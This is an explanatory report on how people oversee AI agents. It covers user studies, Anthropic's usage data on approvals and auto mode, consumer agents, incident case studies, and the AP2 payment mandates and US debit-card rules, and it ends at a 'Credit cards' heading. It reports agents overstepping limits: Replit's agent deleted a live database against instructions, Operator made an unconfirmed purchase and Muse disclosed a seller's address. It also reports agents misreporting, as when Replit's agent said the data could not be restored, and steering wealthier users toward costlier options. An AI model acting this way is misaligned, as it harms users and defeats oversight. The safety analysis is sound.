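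Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The participants knew that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. That is well above the rate for Anthropic's testers, but these participants spent minutes on each piece of work and could run their own tests. In 34 of the 43 misses, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a weak safeguard. Time spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks whose defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the others.

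A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. A householder who has just returned the wrong detergent will probably check her next order but may not check the one after that.

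Skill also mattered, with advanced programmers fixing 57 per cent of hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first half of the session to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a firm that plants known mistakes to measure how many its reviewers catch should probably also tell them which ones they missed.

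*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The first used Magentic-UI and seems to draw on the same sessions as that system's own user study, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. Participants and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the price comparisons, the agent estimated the child's price because it couldn't find it, and three participants noticed.

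The one failed pizza order illustrates why a log needs an independent source. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished answers using three different summaries. They recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text that cited evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still get the answer wrong, for example by reading the wrong price.

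The third study compared a full log with a log that also listed requirements and assumptions. People who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the list, compared with 271 without it. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 73 to 77 per cent. But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the list, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. One likely reason is that the list relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The summary on the householder's phone would have the same weakness if the agent filled it in.

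The agent's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that it may not match how the agent reached its answer.

Sometimes the shop causes the problem by using *dark patterns*, which are page designs that manipulate users. Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents, people, and people supervising agents on 16 types. Agents often failed to recognise the patterns, and even when they recognised them, they tended to prioritise finishing the task over protecting the user. Human supervision helped agents avoid more of the patterns, but it was mentally demanding and narrowed the supervisors' attention. In the detergent example, a supervisor who concentrates on the price may overlook the subscription's term.

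### Principals who prefer not to spell it out

Some principals may not want to know what their agents do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people in the United States to report ten die rolls. Each report paid as many cents as the number reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program that reported for them.

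| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to people's moral discomfort with asking for a lie. Someone who writes rules has to enter "report a six" next to a roll of two, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program and avoid thinking of herself as a cheat.

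The 15 per cent figure overstates the problem somewhat, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. Participants could earn at most 60 cents from the rolls. People who gave instructions in ordinary language, as users of AI agents normally do, asked for cheating about 25 per cent of the time, roughly the same as those who wrote rules. The experiments measured what people asked for, not whether they avoided looking at the results, so they are only indirect evidence that some principals prefer not to see. Still, a person who chooses a vague instruction because it is deniable is unlikely to want a detailed log.

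Human agents gave some protection against principals who wanted them to cheat. In the die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, they carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, all now old, carried out about 60 per cent of these requests in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance, and worked best when they named the specific form of cheating and came at the end of the user's instructions.

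This complicates the case for letting principals decide how much they see. A sales manager who tells an agent to "maximise renewals" may be happy never to learn what it promised customers. Those customers need protection that doesn't depend on the manager wanting to know, such as a rule that the agent must not misstate the cancellation terms.

### Steering that one receipt cannot reveal

Even a principal who reads everything can miss a pattern spread across many decisions. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether AI agents recommend more expensive options to users they infer are wealthy. The researchers invented 32 people who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. In about 325,000 runs, agents built on 13 models received identical requests on behalf of these people and chose from fixed lists of 200 flights, health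 insurance plans or doctoral programmes. Depending on the test, an agent could consult a profile, read the person's emails or see no personal information.

Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier people, although nobody had told them to consider wealth. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average gap was $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. On average, the flights recommended to wealthy people cost $85 more than those recommended without personal information, and the flights recommended to poor people cost $51 less.

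A gap of this kind isn't necessarily harmful, since wealthy travellers may want better seats and poor ones may prefer cheaper flights. The harm is much clearer when the user has asked for the cheapest option. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy people and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed other factors against price.

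Suppose the householder asks for a flight to a meeting in Chicago, and the approval screen offers a direct one for $420. The flight exists, the price is correct, the agent's reasons may all be true, and the receipt will be accurate. But neither the screen nor the receipt shows which flight the agent would have recommended if it had thought she was poor. A full log might show that the agent read two emails from her bank before it searched. That would be a good reason for suspicion, but it would not prove that the emails changed the recommendation.

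To find out, someone has to make the same request with different personal information. Priyanshu and colleagues compared people who differed in wealth but were otherwise alike, and also compared each group with runs that had no personal information. The householder could do a simple version of this test by repeating her request from an account without access to her emails. But an agent's recommendations can vary from one run to the next, so a single difference might be due to chance. A consumer organisation or the agent's supplier could run the comparison hundreds of times. If the householder asked for the cheapest flight, she can check more easily by sorting the available flights by price.

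Hiding information from the agent works only if it is the right information. Blocking access to financial details removed most of the gap in the flight tests. Blocking employment details but not financial ones increased GPT-5.5's gap for insurance by 40 per cent. Emails could also reveal wealth when the agent had no profile to consult, although their subject lines alone produced no significant gap.

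Stating a maximum price in dollars worked better than asking for the "cheapest" option, and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The people and the lists of options were artificial, and each test involved only one request, so the size of the effect in real use is uncertain. But setting a maximum takes the householder almost no effort, and she can do it without knowing whether her agent is steering her.

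## Usage data and incident reports: how people supervise agents in practice

Researchers decide when participants in an experiment have to check an agent's work, but people who use their own agents can choose for themselves, and many turn the checks off. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which can see how programmers use Claude Code on real projects, where mistakes have real consequences for them.

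### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they switched on auto-approve. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved everything in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

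Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A *turn* begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, because they can reject an action when asked to approve it. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users have replaced approval steps with live monitoring and may be supervising just as well.

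Another possible explanation is that users grow careless. The prompts are tedious, nothing terrible has happened so far, and users stop looking. The extra interruptions show that users are watching some sessions, but not that they are watching the auto-approved ones, because the 9 per cent is an average that includes sessions in which users still approved each action. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40 per cent of their sessions and ignore those, but interrupt 15 per cent of turns in the others. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the average is still 9 per cent.

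That is an extreme case. Experienced users who still approve by hand would have to interrupt more than twice as often as newcomers, and there is no obvious reason why they would. It seems more likely that at least some people who auto-approve are watching. Interruption rates for auto-approved sessions alone would be much better evidence.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to add context or corrections in about three turns out of a hundred.

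Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some newcomers may not have changed the default setting yet. The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product. The study of experience covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These users probably differed from casual users from the start.

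Live monitoring also requires someone to be present. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch an agent for that long. A user who returns to read the result can still reject it, but can no longer stop the steps that led to it.

### When the agent asks

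Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asks for approval or confirmation.

The agent asks these questions only when it is unsure, so they take less of the user's attention than approving everything. But they depend on the agent noticing that it should be unsure. The householder's agent thought a one-third discount on detergent was good news, so it had no reason to ask her about the subscription. Anthropic concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

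### Beyond programming

The same study looked at agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. For these agents, the researchers could see only single *tool calls*, such as one database search or one email, and had Claude classify about a million of them. Claude judged that 73 per cent had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes judged that a human was involved when none was.

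The 0.8 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, since it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. It is also a share of actions, so it can understate the share of tasks with irreversible outcomes. If a shopping agent makes 100 tool calls to search, compare and fill a basket, and one more to pay, about 1 per cent of its actions are irreversible, but every task it completes ends in an irreversible payment.

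People were involved less often in more complex tasks. Claude found human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This is to be expected, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and fix it before anyone else uses it. As Anthropic points out, trust may develop more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The householder can't test a twelve-month contract the way a programmer tests code. If she lets the agent work and corrects it afterwards, as experienced programmers do, the shop may already have taken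 the order.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data show that many people stop approving actions one by one when they can. A regulator would most need to know how many harmful actions people prevent by watching the agent instead, which the data don't measure.

### What an approval rate can show

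In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97 per cent and suggested that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it.

Suppose that 1,000 prompts include ten harmful commands, and that three users each reject 30 prompts.

| User | Harmful commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | Approval rate |
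|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is fussy about style | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | about 1.4 | about 28.6 | 97% |
| Rejects prompts at random | about 0.3 | about 29.7 | 97% |

All three have the same approval rate, but the first catches every harmful command and the last almost none. A user who read everything and rejected only harmful commands would approve 99 per cent. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent could therefore mean that users became less attentive or that the agent improved. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure, so the two may not be comparable.

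Users' settings are better evidence that they find permission prompts tiresome. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands.

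Such a rule is advance authorisation, like the householder's standing order, and it can allow much more than it seems to. A rule that lets the agent run any program in the Python programming language allows it to add up a column of figures, but also to delete every file in a folder. A user who wrote the rule to avoid being asked about sums has also given up the chance to refuse the deletion.

Turning off approval prompts is sometimes reasonable. For a programmer who works on a copy of a project with good backups, reviewing every command may take more work than recovering from a mistake. But the same programmer may later leave the prompts off on a system that has no backup.

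Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, perhaps partly because rejecting a plan wastes little work. But the rate does suggest that people read plans, and that the same user may pay attention to one kind of request and not another.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those where the classifier reviewed the agent's actions.

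This evidence is useful because it comes from real projects. But users chose whether to keep manual approval, and those who kept it may have done so because their projects were riskier. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so they don't measure the chance of harm in an ordinary session. They fit the experimental result that manual approval misses a great deal, but they can't show how much of the gap the classifier caused.

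### Automatic review as the default

In Anthropic's *auto mode*, the classifier replaces most permission prompts. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle option between approving every action and skipping permissions altogether. At the time, it was a preview that users had to switch on.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers at first to give their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default.

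After repeated blocks, the session falls back to manual approval, or stops if the agent is running without a screen where someone could respond. Auto mode blocks some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user agrees to them. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Auto mode also suspends very broad rules, like the one for Python, so it adds a check for people who had written such rules.

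The change gives users fewer reasons to look at what the agent is doing. If the agent finds a safer route after a block, the user may never think about what it tried first. The company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permissions, and about 10 per cent of its sessions since mid-May included a block. A firm that reads the records of these blocks can learn where its agents tend to overreach, though it has to allow for harmless actions that the classifier blocked by mistake. Collecting the records takes no extra work.

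Approval prompts also reduce how much work gets done. Anthropic found that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25 per cent more proposed code changes than those who didn't. Busier programmers may have been more likely to adopt it, so the effect of removing the prompts is probably smaller.

The new default will also make later usage data harder to interpret. The 20 per cent figure for newcomers came from a product that required approval by default. A person who started in September 2026 would, from her first day, have let most actions run without approval, whether or not she trusted the agent.

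### What Dots and Muse ask and show

Consumer agents serve users who know much less about software. OpenAI's Dots work in the background between conversations, with their own browser and access to any apps the user connects. Meta's equivalent, Muse, can order groceries or call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

Meta and OpenAI both require the user to confirm purchases. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each Muse purchase needs a separate approval, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. OpenAI's wallet has a similar rule for Dots.

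For other actions, users choose what a dot can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules" for setting these preferences and a separate check before a dot acts. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

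OpenAI's examples show more clearly what counts as sensitive. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy but waits for approval before requesting a refund. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes a similar story about an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Both dots could read and draft freely but waited for approval before dealing with anyone else. This is a sensible place to stop because a draft doesn't commit the user to anything.

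Users can also give standing permissions. OpenAI lets users of apps connected to ChatGPT refuse an action, allow it once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account. Some personal accounts also offer "always allow", but employer-managed workspaces don't. Allowing future low-risk actions saves a lot of clicking, but the user has to trust OpenAI's judgment of which actions are low-risk. A user might agree that archiving a newsletter is low-risk but disagree about accepting a meeting.

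Since 2 December 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or she clears her cookies, the small files that keep her logged in. She approves the dot's access to the site, but not each thing it does there. If the householder approves a login to her usual shop, she may have forgotten about it by the time the dot uses it again. The dot's visits appear to the shop under the account she has used for years.

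OpenAI and Meta both try to keep passwords away from the agent. OpenAI says that with the password manager 1Password, the model does not see the password. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse, Meta's agent, doesn't see real credentials either, and that everything it does outside its own virtual computer passes through a check it cannot override. Meta designed the system assuming that an attacker might already be manipulating the agent. These precautions limit theft and hijacking, but they help less against the agent's own mistakes, such as ordering the wrong detergent, because it can make those without seeing a password.

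The records differ in how much they would help a user decide whether to ratify something. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI browsing agent that came out before Dots, works from screenshots of its browser window. OpenAI keeps these in the conversation history, along with the chats and browsing history, until the user deletes them. A screenshot of the detergent offer would be excellent evidence because it would show the shop's terms rather than the agent's account of them, but the user would have to find it among the screenshots of every other page the agent opened. Dots users can review the work and give feedback as it progresses. Muse keeps each user's data on her own virtual computer, which Sheasha calls the system of record for everything the user puts into Muse.

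A user can pause one of OpenAI's dots at any time, but to end its access to a website, she also needs to sign out or clear the cookies. Muse does not see the real credentials, so cutting off its access should not depend on its cooperation. Neither pausing an agent nor cutting off its access cancels an order that a shop has already accepted. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls a dot "an extension of you", which is close to the legal view that software is a tool and that its user is responsible for what it does.

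### Three incidents

The best-known incidents tend to happen to people with an audience, such as a newspaper reporter testing a product or an investor describing his project online. Companies also choose which of their own cases to publish. Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Most firms would keep such a near miss to themselves. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail, but they show which controls failed and what the person could have known.

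In February 2025, a *Washington Post* reporter asked Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator could pay through his grocery account, and OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but it placed a $31.43 order without asking. The reporter could have followed its browser on the screen, but he learned of the purchase only from a card notification. By then he could undo it only by cancelling with the shop in time or getting a refund.

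An approval step would have prevented this purchase if a system outside the agent had enforced it. Operator was supposed to ask, but nothing stopped the payment when it didn't. A card that required the reporter's fingerprint for each purchase would have worked. So would a $20 spending limit, but not a limit high enough to cover a week's groceries. The card notification and the activity log could only record the purchase, though the notification, unlike the log, reached him without his having to look for it.

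In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with a programming agent from the company Replit. He had repeatedly told it not to change anything without his permission, but it could still alter the live database, and it deleted records of more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin learned what it had done afterward, by reading its messages. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by returning the database to an earlier state.

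Lemkin's instruction, like a spending limit that exists only in the agent's prompt, worked only if the agent obeyed it. The surest protection would have been to give the agent a separate test database and no access to the live one, and Replit's chief executive later promised to separate the two. An approval step before any deletion would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse, and he was probably more alert than most users because he had already forbidden changes. A spending limit would not have helped, since deleting data costs nothing, and a log would only have recorded the deletion. The loss was limited because the data could be restored, though Lemkin might have given up on restoring it if he had relied on the agent's own report.

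Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a September 2026 case in which Matt Robb had Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace sale. Muse could negotiate with buyers and had his address. According to screenshots that Robb posted, it agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup. Robb could have read the exchange, but he didn't realise anyone was coming until after Muse had made the arrangement. He could still cancel the pickup at that point, but he couldn't undo the disclosure of his address.

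An approval step before Muse shared the address would have prevented the disclosure. Live monitoring might have too, if an alert had paused the message before it went out. Neither a spending limit nor a rule requiring approval for every purchase would have helped, because Robb was receiving money. The saved conversation only recorded what Muse had said. The outside check that Sheasha describes may not have caught the disclosure either, since sellers often give buyers an address for collection.

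It is not clear that Muse did anything unauthorised. Sood reports that Meta was investigating whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it had already received. If a court treated Muse like a human assistant, it might find that an instruction to sell something implied permission to arrange its collection, including the place. Even with that authority, a careful assistant would have told Robb beforehand that a stranger was coming to his home, because he needed the chance to choose another meeting place or at least be in.

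## Payment systems: spending limits, signed permissions and disputed purchases

Meta runs both Muse and Facebook Marketplace, so it could investigate Robb's sale using its own records. But most purchases pass through several companies, each of which keeps only its own part of the record.

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. When she disputes the charge, the shop can show that the order came through her account, the agent's provider can show her instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction, so the payment service can't rule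 out that the charge came from an earlier request to buy a shirt.

The shop accepted the order because the agent had a valid *access token*, a piece of data that lets an application use an account without the password. Many websites issue tokens through a standard called OAuth. The user signs in to the shop once and agrees that the agent may use her account, and the agent then sends the token with each request. If the token covers checkout, it may still allow purchases weeks later, when she has asked the agent only to browse. The agent's provider has her instruction not to buy, but the shop doesn't receive it.

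The token authorises a type of action in advance rather than a specific task. The shop can tell from it that the agent may place orders, but not which orders the user wants. Making tokens expire sooner would help only a little, because a one-hour token would still have let the agent buy the shirt during the search.

### Two mandates for one basket

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give shops and payment companies evidence about each particular purchase. It announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in. The first version supported purchases that the user approves on the spot. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases the agent makes while the user is away.

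The protocol relies on *mandates*, which are signed digital records of what a user has permitted an agent to buy. The *checkout mandate* goes to the shop and covers the goods. The *payment mandate* goes to the companies that handle the money and covers the payee, the amount and the card or account. This split protects privacy, since the bank doesn't need to know what the user is buying and the shop doesn't need to know the user's budget.

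A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. If anyone changes the signed text, the check fails. Both mandates also contain a *hash*, a short code computed from the shop's signed basket, so nobody can attach a payment mandate for detergent to a different order.

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps. If the householder is present for her $60 order, they are roughly as follows:

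1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary fixed code with no language model involved.
3. The screen shows the householder the basket and the payment. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet that holds her card details. The credential provider checks the mandate and returns a payment token for this purchase.
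5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches the basket.
6. The shop's payment processor checks the payment mandate and processes the payment. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

AP2 keeps the language model away from the screen because, according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can yet reliably stop attackers from hiding instructions in the text an agent reads. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. But the fixed code can display only what the mandates and the basket contain. AP2 doesn't specify what the basket record must contain, so if the shop leaves out the detergent's twelve-month term, the householder may approve the order without seeing that term.

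Either the user or the agent's provider can sign the permission for a purchase. In one arrangement, the user signs with a digital credential issued by an outside body, such as a bank or wallet company. In the other, the provider asks for her consent and then signs with its own key. The second is simpler to set up, but if she later denies approving the purchase, the main evidence against her comes from a company that may itself be at fault.

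### Buying while the user is away

A user who won't be present for a purchase signs *open* mandates, which set limits instead of listing a finished basket. One example in the documentation is buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first has to repeat back what it thinks she wants, and she confirms it. The open mandates name the agent's key so no other agent can use them.

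When the agent finds a basket that seems to fit, it signs *closed* mandates for that basket and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the basket against her limits on shops and items. The credential provider checks the payment against her limits on payees, amounts, dates and the number of payments. If either can't confirm that the purchase fits, it can ask her to come back and approve the basket herself.

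The householder could allow one payment a month for twelve months, of at most $80 each, to either of two named shops. The agent could then spend at most $960 in a year. A total budget of $720 would lower that maximum, but enforcing it requires a running total, which someone other than the agent should keep.

The protocol is less suited to the goods in her standing order. A list of permitted items covers only one checkout, because the designers have not yet worked out how to use one list for several checkouts without risking duplicate orders. She would have to sign a new list each month or go without a list. AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandate in the documentation lasts an hour, but a standing order would need one that lasts for months.

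None of AP2's standard limits would reliably stop the detergent subscription. Its first delivery costs $8 and comes from an approved shop, so it passes every payment limit. An item list would block it only if the shop gave the subscription a different product number from the single bottle. But developers can define new limits, such as "no commitment beyond this month", and a shop that doesn't recognise a limit has to treat it as unmet. The purchase would then fail or go back to the householder for approval.

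### The card networks' schemes

The card companies are building their own tools, which so far focus on identifying the agent and how it pays. In November 2026 Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, which uses payment credentials to verify them, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI's payment tokens limit an agent's spending with a maximum amount and an expiry date. Neither verifying the agent nor capping its spending would show that the user had asked the shirt-buying agent only to look.

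EMVCo, the technical body behind the standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let the companies involved in a payment find out what the consumer had authorised, information they don't routinely share today. This draft comes closest to what AP2 does. Meanwhile, a shop may have to support several schemes. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make theirs compatible.

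### The shirt again

Luitel lists five things needed to settle a dispute like the one about the shirt, and AP2 supplies a good part of each.

| What Luitel asks for | What AP2 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proof connecting the user's account, the agent and the task | A signed open mandate that names the agent's key | The user's original words |
| Limits specific to the task | Limits on shops, items, amounts and dates | Standard limits on subscriptions, and rules for passing a mandate to another agent |
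| A link between the companies' records | The same basket code in both mandates, and signed receipts | The conversation and search that led to the basket |
| A check before each action | Checks by the shop and the payment companies | Checks on anything other than a purchase |
| Records that reveal later changes | Signatures on mandates and receipts | Rules on how long to keep them and how to retrieve them |

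The missing words matter because the mandate is already a translation. In Luitel's design, the provider keeps the original request and turns it into limits that other companies can enforce, such as fifteen minutes of searching and no purchase. The user approves this version before the agent starts, and an investigator can later compare it with what she wrote. A short-lived reference number for the task would appear in every company's records. (The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would not expressly require such a chain of evidence.)

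Luitel's full article, which Stuff reprinted as *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), concludes that AP2 shows how the evidence could be transmitted but does not determine who bears the loss.

AP2 would probably have stopped the shirt purchase at a shop that requires mandates, because a user who asked only for a search would not have signed one. But a shop that doesn't support mandates can use an ordinary checkout, where the agent's access token works as before. The user might also have an unexpired mandate from last week for clothes under $30. The agent chooses which mandate to present, and the specification doesn't define how. If it presented last week's, the purchase would go through with valid signatures and within every limit, even though the user had only asked the agent to find a shirt.

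### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a particular text and that the text has not changed since. Together, the mandates and receipts can show which basket the shop offered, which limits applied and whether the purchase stayed within them. These records are far better evidence than the agent's own account.

A signature doesn't prove that the user read what she approved, because her fingerprint produces the same signature whether or not she read it. Approvals can be careless, as when Anthropic's testers let through 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw.

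A valid mandate doesn't show that the agent chose well, either. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent, losing the checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman adds that a signature can't prove the agent was free of outside incentives. In Desai and Riedl's example, an agent picks the more expensive of two record players because its developer earns a commission. It could do so under a valid mandate.

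AP2's designers accept this and aim to limit the worst case even when an agent chooses badly. That is a sensible aim for a payment system, but the protection depends on the limit the user sets. An agent with a $5,000 limit could still spend all of it on a badly chosen holiday.

Wagman wants mandates to record priorities as well, with conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would be fairly easy to check if shops marked their goods as refundable or not, but "close to the beach" would be harder. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives an example of how easily even plain instructions become ambiguous. A user asks for "the usual" printer toner, which is out of stock. The agent buys a substitute from a new shop and pays extra for overnight delivery, all within its spending limit and its rule on substitutes. The records show that the software permitted the purchase, but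 a court would have to look at what the user said and did to decide whether she had permitted it too.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers whether a payment provider should treat a purchase as authorised once it meets the most important conditions, or make the user review the terms before every purchase. Requiring review reduces the risk more but makes the product less attractive.

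### Debit cards

When a purchase goes wrong in the United States, whether the user's bank will refund it depends partly on which card she used.

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. This definition seems at first to help the householder if she told her agent to spend no more than $80 and it spent $140, because the agent had no actual authority for the purchase.

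But the definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the permission given. The consumer is fully liable for that person's transfers until she notifies the bank.

Software is not a "person" under the regulation, so it is unclear how the exclusion applies to an AI agent. A bank could argue that the householder made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool, or that she gave her card details to the agent's provider, which is legally a person. She would probably lose either way. Her position is much better if a thief steals the card details from the agent, because the thief never had her permission. A payment is harder to classify if hidden instructions on a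 web page trick the agent into making it, because the attacker controls the payment without ever holding the card.

She should therefore tell the bank as well as disconnect the agent, to protect herself against further payments. She also has to read her statements. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, she may have to bear later losses that a report would have prevented.

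### Credit cards

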